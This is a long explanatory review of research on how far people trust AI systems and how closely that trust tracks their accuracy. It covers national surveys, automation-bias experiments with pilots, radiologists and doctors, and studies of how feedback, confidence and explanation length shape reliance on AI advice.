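Surveys can also ask people about the errors they have seen, but people can report only the errors they notice. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. If one answer in five contained an error and errors were independent, about 89% of people would encounter at least one error after reading ten answers. If one answer in 20 did, only about 40% would. The 57% figure could therefore mean that chatbots are fairly accurate, or that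 readers miss many of their mistakes.

### Differences between countries

Trust varies far more by country than by age. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The figures ranged from 79% in Nigeria and 76% in India to 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland.

Greater reliability is an unlikely explanation, since people in many of these countries use the same products. Chatbots may even be less reliable in India, since those that Suzgun and colleagues tested were least accurate in Hindi. Indians who use chatbots in English may get better answers than those who use Hindi, but the test provides no evidence that their answers are better than the ones Finns get.

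Part of the gap may come from who took the survey. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people, and the Nigerian sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. The gap remained when the Melbourne researchers controlled for age and education, although this can't correct for every difference between people who join online panels and those who don't.

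Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI is more valuable where other services are scarce, for example where few people can see a doctor. Consistent with this, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found that people in the United States without regular access to care trusted AI slightly more for health information. A chatbot's advice can be worth using if the alternative is no advice, even though it is no more accurate for people without a doctor.

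Trust in government may also affect trust in AI. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 32% in Japan and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Japan was also near the bottom for trust in AI. But only 33% of Hungarians trusted their government to regulate AI, while over half were willing to trust AI.

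*A global snapshot of trust and AI*, by the research organization Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), found that people were more likely to trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests than to trust AI companies to do what is right. CIP surveyed about 1,000 people in each of several international rounds between March and August 2025. Trust in chatbots was about 12 points higher than trust in faith and community leaders, and only family doctors and public research institutions were trusted more. Participants also tended to say that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

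These results are compatible with the wariness in other surveys, because a person can have little trust in chatbots and even less in politicians. Where trust in chatbots is high, it may partly reflect how little people trust everyone else. The question about "best interests" also doesn't measure accuracy, since an assistant could seem patient and free of political motives and still give wrong answers. CIP's samples are too small to support strong conclusions about individual countries.

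### Using AI without trusting it

AI use has grown quickly despite the public's doubts. According to Pew Research Center, the share of US adults who use chatbots reached 49% in February 2026, although the question differed slightly from the one it asked in 2024. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also reports that about a quarter of Americans use them daily. The Next Web (2026) reports that 40% of respondents said AI will be worse for society and 71% said it will make their personal data less secure.

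Heavy use of AI and low trust in it conflict less than they seem to. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. But 19% were neither willing nor unwilling, and only 35% were unwilling. The totals would fit even if almost none of that 35% used AI regularly. The study also defines regular use broadly. Among employees, 58% count as regular users of AI at work, including 15% who use it only every few months and 31% who use it at least weekly.

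People who trusted AI more tended to use it more. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 23% of the variation in use is linearly associated with differences in trust.

Much of the rest could come from the benefits of AI and the pressure to use it. In the same study, 73% of people had experienced or seen benefits from AI, such as less time on repetitive tasks, and almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it at work. People may also use AI only where mistakes do little harm, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe but not letting it choose their medication. They also use some AI without deciding to. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries that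 appear with search results.

But people who express caution about AI don't necessarily use it carefully. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes), and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The real figures may be higher, since people tend to underreport behaviour that makes them look bad.

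Relying on unchecked output is over-reliance only when the output is wrong. If an AI tool is nearly always right about a task and mistakes are easy to fix, checking everything may take more time than it saves. In the survey, 56% reported mistakes, which suggests that many people checked too little at least once, but the survey can't show how often this happened. The overall figures also don't show whether employees who distrust AI were more careful than those who trust it.

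### What surveys could measure

Surveys could test the match between trust and reliability more directly by asking people to estimate accuracy. For example, a pollster could ask how many out of 100 news questions a particular chatbot answers correctly, and researchers could then grade 100 of its answers. Ventura and colleagues did something similar with an AI system for skin lesions, but none of the large surveys described here compares people's estimates with a product's measured accuracy.

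The average estimate could still be accurate even if individual estimates were far off. If half the public expected a chatbot to get 60 out of 100 answers right and the other half expected 100, the average estimate would be 80. If the chatbot then got 80 right, the public would look perfectly calibrated, although everyone was wrong by 20 answers. The results would also need frequent updates, because an estimate that was correct last year can be too low for a new model.

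Surveys can show how much people expect from AI, what worries them about it and how they say they use it. But someone who correctly estimates how often AI is wrong may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong, and it takes an experiment to find out whether they can.

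## When do people follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

In experiments, people often follow wrong advice from a machine even when they have better information in front of them. They can also benefit surprisingly little from a system that is more accurate than they are. Wrong advice seems to do the most damage when people didn't ask for it and can't easily check it. People are more likely to ignore right advice after seeing the system make mistakes. It is less clear whether AI is a special case, because wrong advice from a person can do similar harm.

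### Errors of commission and omission

Research on aircraft cockpits separated two forms of over-reliance: acting on a wrong prompt (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that watched the instruments.

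In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, eighty students each made eight short flights, keeping the aircraft on target with a joystick while they watched a map and several gauges. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid gave 88 correct prompts and 6 false ones, and failed to flag the other 6 events. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

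Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false prompts, although the gauges or map contradicted every one.

| Average number of events handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to flag | 3.6 | 5.8 |
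| 6 events with a false prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid never saw the false prompts, and their total implies that they handled all six of those events correctly. The aid still helped overall. Compared with students without it, students with the aid handled about 11 more events correctly when its prompts were correct, about 2 fewer when it missed events, and about 4 fewer when its prompts were false. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid whose failures were still split evenly between missed events and false prompts, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five.

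On average, these students underrated the aid. They thought it flagged 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. Yet they still followed most of its false prompts. Students who thought the aid gave more false prompts followed fewer of them, but this may only mean that those who caught false prompts knew how common they were.

Professional pilots did no better in a similar test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. They then stated on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, so people's descriptions of their own caution can be a poor guide to what they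 will do.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Telling students that they must verify every prompt had no significant effect. Teaching them about the two errors cut the average number of false prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but didn't reduce omissions. This may be because people can doubt a prompt they see, but have no reason to look for an event the system didn't flag.

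All of these errors happened in simulators, and the students took part for course credit. The experiments show that a fallible aid can make people miss things they would otherwise see, but not how often this happens on real flights.

### Wrong suggestions to doctors

Even very experienced radiologists can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

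| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, radiologists in all three experience groups did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but still fewer than half. An employer who looked only at cases where the AI was right would therefore see little benefit from experience.

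The drop is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how often radiologists make such errors in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The comparison is also only between right and wrong suggestions, so without readings that had no suggestion, it doesn't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

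Sánchez, Taib and colleagues (2026) did include that comparison in a study of omission errors. They tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors, but the result closely resembles Skitka's. In both experiments, people with an aid overlooked things they could find without one.

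Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can still follow its mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

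Doctors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. Since only three cases contained errors, a 14-point average drop would mean a drop of about 28 points on those cases if the others were unaffected. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

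Every doctor in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It shows only that doctors can still make many errors after 20 hours of instruction.

### Are AI's mistakes worse than other people's?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and that would not be automation bias. If they are right, the trial shows that bad advice misleads doctors, and it matters little that a machine wrote it.

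The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't show whether the AI label affected doctors' mistakes, because it had no group that saw the same erroneous text attributed to a colleague or a textbook. If such a group did as badly as the doctors who believed the text came from AI, the label wouldn't matter. The trial also had no group without advice, which would have shown how many of the mistakes doctors make on their own.

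Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway can explain much of their apparent deference to wrong AI advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they could not.

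On those figures, about 70% of doctors' agreement with the AI's mistakes might have happened without the AI, because difficult cases lead both to the same wrong answer. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The cases were unusually hard, and the study's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

Other studies give stronger evidence that wrong AI advice causes additional errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell significantly below their baseline when they received incorrect AI recommendations. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Neither result shows whether the same advice from a person would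 have lowered accuracy less.

The closest test of that question supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 doctors in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays each, along with diagnostic advice that was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but about half the doctors read that it came from an AI system, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

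Inaccurate advice made the doctors' diagnoses much worse whether or not it was labelled as coming from AI, and the label had no significant effect on accuracy. Among the 138 radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but this did not make them better at resisting its errors.

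This experiment tested the label on advice written by people, so it can't show whether real AI errors are more persuasive, for example because a chatbot explains them fluently. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that two effects are equal, and with only two wrong suggestions per doctor, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

A much larger experiment did find a difference, but only in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI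 grader.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Labelling the mark as AI-generated widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, held advanced degrees or felt confident with technology, though it is uncertain whether some of these groups differed from other teachers.

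The 22% figure reflects a small difference in marks. The suggested mark was 3 points off, and teachers left nearly half of that error (1.4 points) in place even when they believed a colleague had made it. The AI label added about 0.3 points. There was no group without a suggested mark, so some of the 1.4 points may have come from teachers' own grading habits, but the experiment suggests that the source of a wrong mark matters less than its presence. The task was easy and each teacher graded only one exercise. Harder grading might produce more deference or less.

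The AI label had a clearer effect in Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck's *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024). Participants in this experiment had money at stake in a task that required no special expertise. Knowing that advice came from an AI led them to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, which often harmed other people as well as themselves.

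On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem right about most of the effect in medicine, but wrong if they mean that the source never matters. AI can also do more harm than a colleague even if each mistake is equally persuasive. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing a case, whereas an automated system may offer a diagnosis before they have formed a view. It can also comment on every patient. A colleague who is wrong one time in ten and answers five questions a week makes one mistake every two weeks, while a system with the same error rate that reviews 50 patients a day makes five a day.

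Omission errors are harder to fit into this dispute because the person receives no wrong information. A fair comparison would replace the automated monitor with a human one who misses the same events. If people relaxed just as much with a human monitor, omission errors would also be a general result of sharing a job rather than of automation.

### Aversion, appreciation and unused advice

People can also reject advice they should have taken. Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when its forecasts were better than a person's. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's.

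The two findings are compatible because they come from different conditions. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which summarizes this research, associates aversion with subjective tasks, seeing an algorithm make errors, and lacking control over it. Dietvorst's team later found that even slight control over an imperfect algorithm made people less averse to it. Appreciation is stronger among people who are not experts in the subject.

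Neither tendency is necessarily a mistake. It is sensible to give an algorithm's demand forecasts more weight than a manager's if they are more accurate, and to avoid them if they are less accurate. Aversion causes under-reliance only when it leads someone to reject right advice.

Under-reliance is easy to overlook because a low error rate can still produce many errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with the aid followed 65% of its false prompts and failed to respond correctly to about 6% of its correct ones. But there were 88 correct prompts and only 6 false ones, so each student mishandled an average of five events where the prompt was right and four where it was false. Some of the five were probably slips by a busy student rather than decisions to ignore the aid, but they had the same consequences.

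The most striking case of unused advice comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 doctors in the United States an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and the rest had only the usual resources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

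| | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% |
| Doctors with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with the usual resources. Doctors who had copied its answers would have scored far higher than those who used it as one aid among several.

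The trial didn't measure how often doctors rejected right advice, so what looks like severe under-reliance may have other causes. The researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while doctors wrote their own questions and may have received worse answers. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Others may have agreed with the model but written down less of its reasoning, which would have lowered their scores. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test any of the explanations its researchers offered.

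The result is also three years old, and GPT-4 is no longer a strong model. According to Cusacovich and colleagues, a later randomized trial found that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and more recent studies suggest that gains depend on training or on how doctors and AI work together. In their own experiment, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it. But the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, so it was easier for AI to help than in Goh and colleagues' trial.

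### Results of people and AI working together

Some experiments show people following wrong AI advice and others show them rejecting right advice, so averages over many experiments are more informative than single ones. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did no better than whichever of them was better alone.

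A combination can fail that demanding standard and still help people. Skitka's students handled 88.7 events correctly with the aid and 83.7 without it, but following the aid every time would have got 88 right. They caught some of its errors but mishandled almost as many of its correct prompts. To beat a good system, people have to override it mainly when it is wrong, and many users can't reliably tell when that is.

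The average may also understate what people could achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in this meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people whether their decisions had been right, but those studies differed in other ways too, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement.

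There is less evidence on current chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies only up to mid-2023, so their average mostly describes older systems that gave a prediction or a label. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with large language models, which found potential benefits that varied by task and substantial uncertainty about most outcomes.

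Large medical trials are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when AI highlighted suspicious growths, compared with 40.4% without it.

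These results are consistent with Dratsch and Taib. Doctors may miss some cancers because of AI and still find more overall, just as Skitka's students made new kinds of errors but got five more events right overall. But AI doesn't always help doctors find more cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support raised radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) by 28% but lowered their sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) by 7%. The test cases included far more cancers than ordinary screening would, so it's hard to tell how large the trade-off would be in a real clinic.

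### Conditions that favour each error

Wrong advice is more dangerous when people can't easily check it. Liu and colleagues report that users defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice had large effects for two X-rays where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places doctors are known to overlook. Sánchez suggests the difficulty of checking could also explain why AI has helped more with medical images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

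People don't always check advice, even when checking is easy. Skitka's students only had to look at a gauge, and the Greek teachers had the correct answers listed in front of them. The students were busy steering, but the teachers had no competing task, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

Experience protects some people from wrong advice, but not reliably. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. But in Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion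 was wrong.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 11 studies of how clinicians' expertise affects their use of AI advice. In four of them, experts followed the advice less often than novices did, and the other seven found no clear relationship. The experts who followed less advice weren't necessarily better at telling right advice from wrong. In four of five studies that measured attitudes, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did, which could lead them to reject right advice as well as wrong.

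A system's recent record can lead people to follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed participants ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, which may have made the later errors more convincing, although the study had no group that saw errors from the start. Dietvorst's participants became averse to an algorithm after watching it fail. Someone whose first ten answers from a chatbot are right may therefore trust it much more than someone who catches a mistake on the first day.

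The way advice is presented may also affect whether people follow it. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, doctors could open a finished recommendation, and those given error-free ones scored 84.9%. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors had to prompt the model themselves and barely benefited. The trials used different cases, models and participants, so this comparison is only suggestive, but finished advice is plausibly easier to adopt, whether it is right or wrong.

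*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* varied when AI advice was available to people judging whether two photographs showed the same person. When the advice did not appear with the photographs, people had more opportunity to judge for themselves and relied less on wrong advice. But they also rejected, or never saw, more of the right advice, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

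## Why does trust drift away from accuracy?

People often never find out which of an AI system's answers were right, so they can't use the results to correct misplaced trust. Instead, they judge the system by other signs, such as how confident it sounds or whether it agrees with them. Even people who see the results can misjudge a good system, because it makes too few errors for them to estimate its accuracy from a handful of answers.

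### Learning from right and wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's trust in an AI assistant depends on learning whether it was right. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Some assistants consistently argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistants arguing for the right answer persuaded them 67% of the time and those arguing for the wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two.

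Participants relied heavily on the assistants from the start and became more careful only when they saw evidence of errors. The questions were hard, so people might notice more mistakes in subjects they know well.

People can learn quite fast when to trust an AI if they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people completed 50 rounds in which they saw a cloud of coloured dots, along with an AI's claim about which colour was more common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and then saw the result. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the feedback. When the AI was overconfident, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. They had more trouble with an AI that was usually wrong when it sounded sure, and 44% of them still did little or no better than chance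 near the end.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a simple model in which people adjust their trust in proportion to their surprise:

change in trust = learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, someone who expects a system to be right 90% of the time is slightly surprised by a right answer (1 − 0.9 = 0.1) and very surprised by a wrong one (0 − 0.9 = −0.9). One error therefore lowers their trust nine times as much as one right answer raises it. This stronger reaction to errors isn't a bias, because a system that really is 90% accurate gives nine right answers for every error, which keeps trust about where it should be.

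Trust drifts if people also learn faster from errors than from correct answers. If they weight errors twice as heavily, their trust in a 90% accurate system settles at about 82%. In the experiment, people did learn faster from an overconfident AI's errors than from its correct answers. This was reasonable because a confident mistake was the best evidence that the AI was overconfident.

Confident mistakes can lower trust in an AI even after it becomes reliable again. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), players saw 60 answers from a simulated AI and bet up to 10 cents each time on whether it was right. After ten ordinary answers, one group saw five wrong answers that the AI gave with high confidence. This group then bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for players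 who saw no such run. Their bets had not fully recovered after 45 more ordinary answers. By then the AI was as reliable as the other group's, so the lost trust cost them money.

It is less clear that errors do more damage when they come first. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people who saw an AI succeed first came to over-rely on it, while those who saw it fail first underestimated it. But in the paper's own two experiments, with 713 people, the order of errors had only small effects on behaviour and none on how accurate or trustworthy people thought the AI was. Participants were checking whether a box surrounded a blurred face, so they could usually see for themselves whether the AI was right. First impressions may matter more when people can't check the AI's answers.

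An early error can also cause lasting distrust, because people who stop using a system stop learning how accurate it is. If a system is 95% accurate and its errors are independent, about 23% of new users will see an error in their first five answers. Those who then give up on it never see the later answers that would have restored their trust. Users who see no early errors keep using the system and have a chance to find out that it makes mistakes.

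### Too few errors to judge by

Suppose many users each check 20 answers from a system that is 95% accurate. If errors are independent, about 36% of them (0.95²⁰) would see no errors and so have no direct evidence that the system ever fails. Another 26% would see two or more errors and might conclude that it is 90% accurate at best. Only the 38% who saw exactly one error would get the right figure from their own experience.

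| System's accuracy | Chance of seeing no error in 20 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 14 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 82% | 299 |

As AI systems improve, users need to check many more answers to learn how often the systems fail. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that many common AI applications let people see quickly whether an answer was correct. A programmer, for example, finds out within seconds if code doesn't run. But someone who asks for a summary of a long report may never learn what the summary left out.

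People's impressions of an AI system's accuracy can drift even when they review every answer. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes three experiments with simulated or simple AI systems that were right 80% of the time throughout. Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each of three rounds. When 107 people checked whether the system had found the faces in photographs, their estimates fell between the first round and the last. When 144 people checked whether it had correctly sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, their estimates rose. Estimates also rose among 94 students who saw the passages in varying orders.

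The researchers suspect that mistakes about faces are obvious and memorable, while people who think about which words identify a topic gradually accept the system's reasoning. They did not test this explanation directly.

Some participants also corrected the system's output. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in the face task, but neither effect was statistically significant in the new experiment. People who redrew the boxes around faces did think the system had got worse, more so than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Whether they believed the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference.

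Experienced people with plenty of feedback still adjust their trust at the wrong time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 skilled quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. Teams could let an AI teammate answer alone or mute it, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of their choice. They also muted AIs more on topics where the AIs did worse, such as music. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by never muting, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of decisions to mute came too late and 18% came too early. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, in a 20-question game.

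### Checking less as systems improve

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Some researchers treat it as a separate problem from automation bias, and others see both as results of the same limits on attention. In either case, how closely users check an answer depends on the effort checking takes as well as their opinion of the system.

Checking is worth the effort when

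(1 − *a*) × *L* > *c*

where *a* is the system's accuracy, *L* is the cost of an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of a check that would catch it. Suppose a check takes two minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour. At 90% accuracy each check saves six minutes on average, so the user should check everything. At 99% it saves only 36 seconds, so the user should stop.

Over 1,000 answers, a user who checks the weaker system spends 2,000 minutes and lets no errors through. A user who checks nothing from the better system lets ten errors through but loses only 600 minutes, so checking less is not always a mistake. It becomes one when people carry the habit over to tasks where the system is less accurate or errors do more harm. Even at 99% accuracy, a two-minute check is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 200 minutes. People may also check too little when the harm falls on someone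 else, as when a busy doctor saves time and a patient bears the risk.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, Romeo and Conti (2025) argue that automation bias has causes besides too much trust, including workload, professional experience, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking. An earlier review they cite found that people are more likely to rely too much on automation when it is hard to verify that it is working. It also found that greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because users often stop questioning a system they consider highly reliable.

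Several studies support this broader view. In one, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how much dermatologists relied on an AI system. In another, people choosing job candidates made better decisions when they examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. They examined the recommendations less when a dashboard combined everything into a single score, although this didn't measurably harm their decisions. In a third, people with less time to decide moved closer to the AI's suggestion, though less so on a task that required more reasoning.

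Romeo and Conti compare these studies without combining their results, so their review can't establish which cause matters most. But it helps explain why Skitka's students could underrate their computer aid and still follow most of its false prompts. Accepting an answer can save effort, even for someone who knows the system makes mistakes.

### Length, confidence and other surface cues

When an answer is hard to check, people look for signs of reliability in the answer itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to the answer, which users don't normally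 see.

The models' own probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates of whether the answers were right did this only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it. On multiple-choice questions, people also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were.

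In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanations. People gave lower estimates when an explanation began by expressing doubt and higher ones when it began by expressing certainty. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording would be a helpful cue if assistants used it only when they were likely to be right, but current assistants often sound sure when they are wrong.

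The models in these experiments are old, and most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. The researchers also chose questions that the models got right only 50% to 63% of the time, so the degree of overconfidence may not apply to today's assistants. The effect of length is probably more general, because a user who can't assess an argument can still see how long it is.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives more recent evidence that explanations can make errors harder to reject. On visual reasoning puzzles, people who saw an explanation written by a language model recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right recovered from 37.5%. But people who saw the probability also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers (75.8%, compared with 84.2% for those who saw an explanation).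 Neither the explanation nor the probability clearly improved overall accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone.

Quiz players relied on surface cues too. Gor and colleagues found that the best sign of a right answer was an explanation that showed understanding of the question, which predicted correctness with 76% accuracy. Players' choices were more closely related to simple features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. However, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question were more likely both to be right and to persuade players. The study was observational, so these features may not have caused the players' choices.

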